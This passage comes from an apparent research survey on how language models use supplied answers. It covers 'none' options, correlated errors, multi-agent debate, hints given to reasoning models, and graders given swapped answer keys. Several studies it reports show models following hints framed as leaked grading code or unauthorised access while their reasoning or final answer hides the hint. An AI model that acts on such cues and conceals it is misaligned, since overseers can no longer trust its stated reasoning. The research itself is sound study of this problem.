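| Missing, not mentioned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

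The human figures come from four people who each answered 25 questions per version. Their scores barely changed between versions, while GPT-4o lost about 18 points even when the prompt stated that "none" was a possible reply.

MC-Test is the fairest of the three tasks because the stronger models nearly always knew the answer. On the other two, they often failed to pick the right option when it was listed, so they had little basis for noticing when it was missing. The scoring also explains some of the lowest figures. When the prompt mentioned "none-of-them", only that reply counted as right, but the open-weight models often wrote their own answer instead.

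Offering "none" as an option can also make a model less likely to choose the right answer. The researchers replaced one wrong option with "none-of-them" in lists that still contained the right equation. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 15.3%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did no worse.

#### Instructions, size and training

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple sums with two answer options, both wrong. One prompt asked "What is 0 + 0?", offered 1 and 4, and told the model to answer only with A or B. Some prompts warned that the right answer might be missing, some gave no warning, and some told the model to choose an option even if both were wrong. The last three columns below show how often models rejected both options or gave the right sum. All figures are percentages.

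| Model | Accuracy, one option right | Both wrong, warning | Both wrong, no warning | Told to choose anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 100 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 18.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4 | 86.4 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
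| Qwen2-Math 7B, base | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, preference-trained | 89.1 | 53.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, base | 100 | 99.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, instruction-trained | 86.4 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, preference-trained | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o could do the sums but picked a wrong number almost every time. The larger Llama models rejected the options far more often than the 8B version, although the 405B model did worse than the 70B one without a warning.

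A base model has only learned to continue text, without later training to follow instructions or match people's preferences. Góral and colleagues argue that this later training can make a model less likely to question a prompt. Their Qwen2-Math results fit that, but DeepSeekMath's preference-trained version had a perfect score. The base models' high scores may also come from ignoring the instruction to "respond solely with A or B" and completing the sum, which earns full marks, rather than from better judgment. A model that obeys the instruction gets no marks.

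The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. Llama 3.1 405B's score without a warning rose from 42.5% to 80.2% when averaged over six versions of the instruction, while Claude 3 Haiku's stayed below 1%. Letting models reason before answering raised the scores substantially. When the options were random nouns such as "chair", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one as the answer to a sum.

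Góral and colleagues also gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three with no right option. They report that over 80% of the participants struggled with those three, which is inconsistent with their other figures. Participants spotted 2.02 of the three on average, or 101 in total, and 14 people spotted none. The other 36 people therefore spotted 101 of a possible 108, missing only seven, so at most 21 of the 50 participants (42%) missed any.

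#### Current models

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right option from ten-option maths questions. They let the models reason. In the prompt, they told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid and stated the scoring: 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

| Model | Accuracy, right option present | Picked a wrong option when it was missing | Same, on questions solved in every earlier run |
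| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column shows that not knowing the answer explains little of the problem. These models still picked a wrong option when the correct answer was missing, even though they had reliably found it when it was listed. GPT-5 mini did so 46.5% of the time on a small set of general-knowledge questions.

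Changing the penalty from −0.5 to −2 made almost no difference, but adding an instruction to abstain if no option was valid did. On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring, and 9.1% when it also included the instruction. The scoring hardly justifies guessing on questions a model can reliably solve, although it does make an option with more than a 20% chance of being right worth choosing on average.

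Models reject every option in a list more often when the options are implausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested Jev and similar models on lists where "none of the above" was the only right choice. The models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random. When the other options were the question's original wrong options, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on a general question-answering dataset and 7% to 37% of the time on European human rights cases.

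A printed "none" option has a drawback, as a caveat does. Eltahir and colleagues tested reading questions with "none" printed as an option and with the pooled list, where the instructions merely allowed "none". Printing it cut the share of unanswerable questions that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered from 69.8% to 24.2%, but raised the share of answerable questions it declined from 4.6% to 16.4%. The models in this test answered without extended reasoning, which probably made their results worse.

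### When the candidates share an error

When the candidate answers come from several models, the model reading them can see how many agree. As with candidates from a single source, this agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the candidates share errors, and different language models often make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%,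 below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Suppose three models each get 700 of the same 1,000 yes/no questions right. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 343 questions and all three are wrong on 27. Now suppose 200 of the questions contain a trap that all three models fall into, such as a common misconception. On the other 800, their errors are independent and each model is right 87.5% of the time, so each still gets 700 right.

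| | Independent errors | 200 shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three right | 343 | 536 |
| All three wrong | 27 | 202 |
| Two right, one wrong | 441 | 230 |
| One right, two wrong | 189 | 33 |
| A unanimous answer is right | 93% | 73% |
| A two-to-one majority is right | 70% | 87.5% |

With these shared errors, three matching answers are barely better evidence than one answer from a model that is right 70% of the time. A split vote is then more reliable than a unanimous one, because disagreement means the question isn't one that produces the shared errors.

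Suppose a fourth model reads three candidates that all say "yes", but on its own it gives "no" an 80% probability and doesn't tend to make the same errors. If the candidates' errors were independent, it should switch, since "yes" would now have a 76% chance of being right. With the shared errors, it should keep "no", which has a 60% chance. The prompt is the same in both cases, so the model can't determine from the candidates alone whether it should switch.

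Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, express this loss as a number of effective independent voters. For three voters, it is

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is. In the example, ρ is 0.58, so the three models count as about 1.4 voters.

### Seeing other models' answers and reasoning

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's replies and answer again, usually with a majority vote at the end.

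In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 exam questions. When the copies disagreed, each answered again in three separate runs. In one run it reconsidered alone, as a control; in another it saw only the others' answers; and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

| | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions |
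| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| After reconsidering alone | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| After seeing the others' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| After seeing answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% |

Individual copies of the model became more accurate after seeing the others' reasoning, but their majority vote was no more accurate than when each copy reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, seeing the reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong. Including the reasoning also used 57% more tokens.

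The copies mostly followed the larger group. In a separate test with four supplied answers, accuracy was 5.6% when none was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. When only one was right, the three wrong answers usually outweighed it. Reasoning before answering may help. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), it cut the rate at which models adopted a majority's wrong answer from 13.3% to 6.7%.

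Reasoning supplied by others can have the opposite effect. Hao and colleagues gave three models a single wrong answer on questions chosen because GPT-4o was likely to adopt a wrong answer supplied in the prompt. Adding a plausible but wrong rationale raised the rate at which the models adopted the answer from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Padding that didn't address the question raised GPT-4o's rate but lowered DeepSeek's, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the rise.

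Batra and colleagues measured the effects of final answers and reasoning separately in debates between copies of Qwen3.5-9B. The other copies' final answers alone shifted a copy's log-odds toward their choice by 0.59, while their reasoning without the final line shifted them by 1.31. Reasoning usually makes the conclusion obvious, so the larger figure probably includes some of the answer's effect.

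In tests of three small open-weight models, debate among three copies of the same model was more accurate than a vote on their first answers by only about one percentage point or less. Compared with having each copy reconsider alone, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. On questions where the copies disagreed at first, they counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication.

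### Losing to the best model or to a simple vote

Debate between models is more likely to lower accuracy when strong and weak models are mixed. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, combined GPT-4o mini, which scored 82.6% alone on a set of exam questions, with two copies of a model that scored 34.0%. A majority vote of their first answers scored 65.8%, and two rounds of debate lowered this to 58.8%. On commonsense questions, debate lowered the scores of all ten combinations of models tested, by 0.8 to 8.0 points, though the smaller drops are within the margin of error. On grade-school arithmetic, debate raised the scores of six of the ten combinations.

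In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four different models, drawn from a pool ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The teams held four rounds of discussion and then voted. Each score below covers 100 problems.

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote without discussion | 83.0% | 73.0% | 44.0% | 14.0% | 61.0% |
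| Vote after discussion | 86.0% | 76.0% | 51.0% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Best single model | 86.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 29.0% | 73.5% |
| After discussion, expert named | 86.0% | 83.0% | 60.0% | 36.0% | 75.0% |

Discussion beat independent voting on all five tests but never beat the best single model. With 100 problems, only the 10.5-point gap on MATH-500 is large enough to be meaningful. Pappu and colleagues report losses of up to 41.1% relative to the team's "expert", but on these tests the expert is whichever member got that question right. When they told the team who the expert was, the team beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but nobody could give a real team that information without already knowing the answers.

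*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theory of why voting may produce most of the accuracy gain from debate. It treats each round of debate as a Bayesian update on the other models' answers. Under this assumption, the participants' average accuracy is expected to stay the same from round to round. Voting still helps because even a small lead for the right answer makes it likely to win. Hao's copies did become individually more accurate, so real debates don't follow the theory exactly.

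Debate can also be more accurate than voting when both use the same number of model calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), where models inferred product attributes from text and images, a debate between two copies of GPT-4o scored 87.91%, compared with 86.69% for a vote of ten independent answers.

### Merging drafts

A model can also read several drafts and write the final answer. Unlike a vote, this can recover a right answer that only one draft reached, or combine correct steps from different drafts. In *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote eight solutions to each problem from four maths contests, and a model of the same size then merged them.

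| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote of eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Merged without training | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Merged after training | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |

When the model had not been trained to merge drafts, merging scored lower than majority voting on both AIME contests and slightly higher on the other two. With drafts from the model's faster mode, which skips extended reasoning, untrained merging scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 18.1% for majority voting. But solving each problem once from scratch with extended reasoning scored 50.9%, far better than merging the weak drafts.

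The training worked best when most, but not all, of the examples had a wrong majority answer. Zhao and colleagues trained the merging model on sets of drafts where the majority was wrong, plus half as many sets where it was right, and reached 70.7% on AIME 2024. Training only on sets with a wrong majority gave 64.2%, hardly better than no training. Training on every available set, most of which had a right majority, gave 66.2%.

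## Hints given to models that reason before answering

Most current models can write a long chain of thought before they answer. They can use it to check a reference answer against their own work, and researchers can search it for signs that the model used the reference answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, designed the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to an option it had not chosen. When the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The follow rate in such tests is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.

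The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. There were six types of hint:

| Hint | What the prompt contains |
| --- | --- |
| User's opinion | The user thinks the answer is X but wants to hear the model's view |
| Earlier answer | An invented earlier reply in which the model chose X |
| Visual marker | Ten solved examples with a black square beside the right option, then the real question with the square beside X |
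| Metadata | Tags that list X as the answer |
| Leaked grading code | A short program, labelled as hidden from the model, that accepts only X |
| Unauthorised access | A statement that the model has broken into a system and that X is correct |

The last three hints imply that X is the official answer. If the model has no reason to doubt that, switching to X is a good way to get the question right, even if it amounts to cheating. The test therefore measures whether the model discloses the hint in its reasoning more than whether it gives the hint the right weight.

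Chen and colleagues adjusted for answers that change by chance. Let p be the share of answers that switch to the hinted option, q the share that switch to any other option, and n the number of options. If chance changes fall evenly on all the options, the share of switches that the hint caused is

1 − q/((n − 2)·p)

Suppose there are four options, p is 20% and q is 4%. Chance then accounts for about 2 of the 20 points, so the hint caused 90% of the switches. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in 45% of the switches, the adjusted rate is 45/90, or 50%. Chen and colleagues reported adjusted rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

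### A replication with thirty models

In July 2026, researchers repeated the experiment with ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight reasoning models. People designed the tests and an automated system ran them. Every model still followed some wrong hints. Almost all the models followed them more often on GPQA than on MMLU, plausibly because GPQA's questions are harder and the models were less sure of their answers.

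These results contradict some of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. According to the Claude Opus 4 card, the model used clues in the prompt much less than earlier models did, and "in some settings essentially not at all". Later cards described such tests as no longer workable. The replication found that newer Claude models follow hints less often than the older models in the original experiment, but still far more often than "essentially not at all".

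Among the wrong hints, the leaked grading code influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5 far more than any other, while the user's opinion had almost no effect. The model followed the visual marker on 24% of the questions where the marker pointed to a wrong option. A test that used only the user's opinion would have made the model seem to ignore hints.

The models followed right hints more often than wrong ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean they could tell the two apart. A right hint can cause a switch only if the model's first answer was wrong. For most models, that left between 11 and 83 questions per dataset, and the models were probably unsure about many of them. The wrong hints covered nearly all the questions, including the easy ones. A fairer comparison would also give the models wrong hints on the questions they had missed. Models also correct some of their errors without a hint. When simply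 asked again, Sonnet 4.5 corrected about 15% of its errors and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%.

### Accuracy with right and wrong hints

The replication measured switches, but other experiments measured how hints change accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 medical exam questions with five options each. The hint stated that a given option was correct. All figures are percentages.

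| | ChatGPT 5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without a hint | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| Accuracy with a right hint | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Gave the wrong hinted answer | 74 | 80 | 85 |

By the accuracy identity, such hints would raise these models' accuracy only if more than about 86% to 88% of the hints were right, which is almost the models' accuracy without hints.

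The prompt may partly explain why models followed the hint so often. It gave no source or caveat for the hint, and it asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. A model could also take a flat statement that an answer is correct as an instruction to give that answer.

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on problems without answer options, 100 from each of four datasets. They told the models to write out their steps. The hint came either from "my professor" or from a line of supposedly restricted data. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems, wrong hints lowered Gemini's accuracy from 68.04% to 44.96% and GPT-4o's from 67.68% to 58.18%.

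The losses were smaller on the other datasets. On MATH-500, where Gemini scored 92.47% without a hint, wrong hints lowered its accuracy by 5.36 points. Without a hint, GPT-4o solved only 17.53% of the problems from AIME, a maths contest, so its accuracy could not fall far. But initial accuracy can't explain all the differences. Gemini solved about 68% of the problems in each of GSM-Hard and AIME without a hint, yet wrong hints lowered its accuracy by 23 points on GSM-Hard and 9 on AIME.

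Correct hints helped most on hard problems. On a set of logic problems, they raised Gemini's accuracy from about 41% to 82% and GPT-4o's from 34% to 62%. But the models often failed to repeat an answer that was in the prompt. When the professor supplied the correct answer to an AIME problem, GPT-4o gave that answer only 47.92% of the time.

These accuracies exclude responses that broke the required format, so they show only part of the effect. The table shows Gemini's results on the 100 AIME problems when the hint stated the answer directly. The last column is calculated from the other two.

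| Hint | Responses in the required format | Accuracy among these | Right answers out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73 | 68.5% | 50 |
| Right, from the professor | 71 | 94.4% | 67 |
| Right, restricted data | 53 | 92.5% | 49 |
| Wrong, from the professor | 35 | 62.9% | 22 |
| Wrong, restricted data | 36 | 61.1% | 22 |

A wrong answer from the professor lowered the published accuracy by less than six points, but Gemini's usable right answers fell from 50 to 22. The right answer from restricted data seemed to raise accuracy by 24 points, but Gemini gave one fewer usable right answer than without a hint. Marioriyad and colleagues don't explain the formatting failures. Gemini may have kept checking wrong hints until it reached the 3,000-token limit, but that wouldn't explain the failures when the hint was right.

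### Does reasoning protect against a wrong hint?

Reasoning seems to protect a model from wrong hints best when the model can verify the answer itself. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave R1 445 puzzles about the order of a few objects, such as birds on a branch. Without a hint, R1 solved all of them, though in one case it gave the full order instead of choosing an option. Cornish and Rogers then added a "dev note" with A as the correct answer, which was wrong for 299 of the puzzles. R1 switched from the right answer to A on 31 of these (about 10%).

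R1 almost always began its reasoning by solving the puzzle correctly. It then rechecked its work or considered other arrangements in 99.7% of cases with a wrong note and about 63% of cases without a note. The clues usually allowed only one order, so rechecking confirmed the right answer.

When R1 gave the note's wrong answer, its reasoning often contained the right one. In one case, it worked out that the raven was second from the right, which was option B. Because the note contradicted this, the reasoning included the possibility that the question might count positions from the other end. It still identified B as correct under the standard interpretation, but R1's final answer was A.

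The medical hints were worded much like the dev note, but the models followed them about 80% of the time. Those questions depend on medical knowledge, which a model can't verify from the question alone, and the prompt allowed little written reasoning. The models also differed, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered most. But the higher follow rates on GPQA also suggest that models are more likely to follow a hint when they can't work out the answer themselves. This fits the earlier result with fabricated evidence, where reasoning made Qwen-turbo more likely to accept false claims it couldn't check.

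Reasoning doesn't reliably protect models from irrelevant text either. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) added a short passage to 60 graduate-level economics problems. The passage looked relevant but didn't suggest an answer or change the solution. Across 38 models, it lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and models that reason by default lost about as much as models that can't reason. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't significantly reduce the loss caused by the passage. Some of the accuracy lost to a wrong hint could therefore come from distraction rather than from the answer it suggests.

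### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The hints were always wrong. They belonged to the same six categories but were worded more explicitly. For example, the "user's opinion" became the opinion of a Stanford professor. Another model judged whether the reasoning both mentioned the hint and relied on it. The table leaves out the visual hint, which rarely changed an answer. The follow rates are calculated from the published counts.

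| Wrong hint | Follow rate | Reasoning mentioned and relied on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% |
| Professor's opinion | 34% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 26% | 69.9% |
| Grading key | 47% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 54% | 79.4% |

The models' overall mention rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models didn't have consistently higher rates. Models disclosed hints from a grading key or a break-in more often than social hints, whereas the models in Chen and colleagues' study tended to hide those sources.

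#### The disagreement about DeepSeek R1

Young found a rate of 74.8% for R1, compared with 39% in the original study, and suggests that more explicit hints may partly explain the difference. But the July 2026 replication also found a much higher rate than the original study, even though it used the original wording.

The choice of judge probably explains much of the difference. In the replication, two models judged whether R1's reasoning disclosed the hint in the same set of responses. Claude 3 Opus gave a disclosure rate close to the original figure, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher one. They disagreed, for example, on a response about an 87-year-old patient who understands her condition and refuses insulin. R1 repeatedly concluded that the doctors should respect her decision, but leaked code in the prompt marked a different option, seeking a court-appointed guardian, as correct. R1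 wrote in its reasoning that it would "go with that, but I need to reason", and later returned to its first conclusion, but it chose the guardian as its final answer.

Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the hint was disclosed in R1's reasoning, because the reasoning mentioned the code several times and R1 then switched its answer. Claude 3 Opus judged that it was not, because the reasoning included arguments against using the code. Both readings are defensible, and there are no reference answers for checking such judgments.

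R1 also followed wrong hints far less often in the replication than in the original study. The judge can't be the cause, because measuring this rate requires only the answers. Running some of the questions through a second provider gave similar results, and the cause is still unknown.

#### Reasoning and final answer

People who use a model often see only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study to *Lie to Me*, searched for keywords in 10,506 responses that had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%.

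Young interprets this pattern as suppression. It could also be ordinary brevity, since a final answer usually gives only the reasons for the chosen option. Either way, the reader doesn't learn about the hint. In the insulin case, R1's final answer gave an argument that a guardian would be prudent but didn't mention the code.

#### Hints that need no working out

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for difficult steps, not as a complete account of what influenced the answer. This could explain why some hints go unmentioned. A model can copy a letter or number without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it.

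The results in *Unspoken Hints* fit this explanation. Gemini's reasoning never mentioned the hint when the professor stated the right answer to an AIME problem. When the professor instead gave an expression with two arithmetic operations, which Gemini had to evaluate to get the same answer from the hint, the reasoning mentioned the hint 78% of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that searching a model's reasoning for words that refer to the hint can mislead, since a model may mention a hint without relying on it. It also argues that reasoning can leave out the hint and still be faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its answer.

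### Why right hints get fewer mentions

On the ordering puzzles, R1's reasoning mentioned the dev note in 94.6% of cases when the note was wrong and 1.4% when it was right. In the July 2026 replication, all thirty models mentioned wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of about 34 percentage points. For the newer closed models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning. In the medical study, Claude's explanations mentioned 51% of the wrong hints and none of the right ones. Mentioning the wrong hints didn't make Claude any less likely to follow them.

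One likely reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own work, and the model has to resolve the conflict, usually in writing. A correct hint agrees with a sound solution, so the model can reason without mentioning it.

However, R1 rechecked its work less often when the note was right. It did so on 45.2% of those puzzles, compared with 62.3% of the same puzzles without a note. It mentioned the note on only two of these 146 puzzles. Cornish and Rogers conclude that the note changed R1's behaviour even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

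Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure it. When the reasoning mentions a right hint, a judge may be unable to tell whether the model relied on it, because the rest of the reasoning also supports the answer. In the replication, when the researchers counted any mention of the hint, the median gap fell from 34 points to 21. Models also sometimes switch to the right answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Chen and colleagues' adjustment removes too few of these switches because they aren't spread evenly across the options. When the researchers left out questions that the model sometimes got right without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points. All thirty models still showed a gap under each of these adjustments.

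Searching a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out whether a correct answer has leaked into a test. The leak would raise the model's score, but its reasoning would often look like an ordinary solution.

Hint experiments may also be a poor measure of how well models explain their behaviour in general. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for improving models' explanations that gained 35 points in tests with planted hints but only two on ordinary benchmark questions.

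### When a supplied answer improves the reasoning

Supplying the right answer can help a model find a sound solution, as well as giving it something to copy. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B the right answers to 50 questions it had failed in all eight attempts, and asked it to write reasoning that led to each answer. For more than half of the questions, GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent and found no sign that the model had seen the answer.

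One question was which renewable energy source produces the most consistent power. Without the answer in the prompt, Qwen chose hydroelectric energy on the assumption that water always flows. When the prompt gave geothermal energy as the answer, Qwen wrote that hydroelectric output varies with the season and location, while a geothermal plant can run continuously.

Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let z be a piece of reasoning, and let u(z) be the probability that the model gives the reference answer after writing it. Let μ be the average of u over the reasoning that the model writes unaided. By Bayes' rule,

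P(z given the question and answer) = P(z given the question) × u(z)/μ

Reasoning that is more likely than average to lead to the reference answer therefore becomes more common. The new average of u is

μ + Var(u)/μ

where Var(u) is the variance of u. Suppose half of the model's unaided reasoning leads to the reference answer 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The average is 30%. Once the model has the answer, the better kind makes up five-sixths of its reasoning, and the average rises to 43%.

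The formula assumes that a model with the answer in its prompt writes reasoning in exactly these proportions, which nothing guarantees. Also, u measures whether the reasoning leads to the reference answer, not whether it is sound. If the reference answer is wrong, the formula favours reasoning that leads to the wrong answer. This is a danger because models can argue convincingly for wrong answers, as those in Ajwani and colleagues' study did.

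Lin and colleagues used the effect for training. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the right answer more likely and trains the model to reason in a similar way without seeing the answer. Training on general questions raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on GPQA's hardest subset from 21.46% to 40.91%, compared with 35.35% for the best competing method. Across six benchmarks, the lead over the best competing method was smaller, at 44.75% against 43.46%. They also instruct the model in the training prompt not to reveal that it has seen the answer. This suits the method's purpose, but it might also teach a model not to mention hints in its reasoning, which they did not test.

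#### Partial hints in mathematics

A partial hint suggests a method without giving the answer. *Give me a hint* (Agrawal, Singla and colleagues, 2024) tested such hints on 700 maths problems with 11 models that are now obsolete. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the hints after seeing each problem and its answer. One hint was to use the binomial theorem to find a coefficient.

Helpful hints raised average accuracy from 53.55% to 56.15%. Misleading hints lowered it to 46.74%, and hints from a different problem to 46.28%. The effects varied by model type, as the accuracies below show.

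| Models | No hint | Helpful | Misleading | From another problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2 billion parameters | 33.1% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| Base models | 53.9% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 28.7% |
| Instruction-trained | 54.7% | 56.0% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| Maths-trained | 61.8% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Closed models | 66.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 69.3% |

The closed models gained the most from helpful hints and lost little from misleading ones. Hints from another problem hurt the base models most, and these models did worse even with helpful hints.

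Agrawal and colleagues compared hints with few-shot examples, which gave the models answers to other problems. They conclude that hints work better than direct answers because hints leave the model free to find its own solution. But they never gave the models the answer to the problem at hand, so the experiment can't show whether a partial hint is better than a reference answer.

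## Graders and labellers that set aside the reference they were given

A model that answers exam questions should reject a wrong reference answer if it can. But a model that grades other people's answers against a key is asked to report whether each answer agrees with the key, so if the key is wrong, following the prompt means marking correct answers wrong. Similarly, when a prompt defines the labels a model must assign, the definition determines which label is right, even if the model learned to use the word differently.

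### Swapping the answer key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders apply a reference answer that contradicts their stored knowledge. They took about 3,450 questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. For a question asking who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an American actor.

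Thirteen models then graded two answers to each question, one giving the original reference answer and one giving the replacement, against both versions of the key. The right verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the key, so "Bing Russell" is correct under the changed key and "Shere Khan" is not. The measure is

gap = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the changed key

where each accuracy covers both answers. A grader that always applied the key would have a gap of zero.

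Random replacements were other answers of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. For plausible replacements, GPT-5 wrote believable mistakes, and Lee and colleagues kept only those that all 13 graders had judged wrong. NQ-Open and PopQA contain general-knowledge questions, SciQ contains science questions, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, with the average over the four datasets in the last column.

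| Grader | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | Plausible, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 4.6 |
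| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points of accuracy, although Lee and colleagues write that all the graders lost substantial accuracy. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. On every dataset, the Qwen3 versions trained to reason before answering had smaller accuracy gaps than the ordinary versions.

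Random replacements caused larger gaps than plausible ones. Real mistakes in answer keys are probably more often outdated or nearly right than absurd, so the last column is likely a better guide to what happens in practice.

#### Two ways to ignore the key

The gap averages two kinds of failure. The next table separates them, showing the percentage of verdicts that four of the graders got right on NQ-Open with random replacements.

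| Key | Answer being graded | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen3 30B, reasoning | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | Correct | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Original | Replacement | Incorrect | 98.5 | 88.1 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
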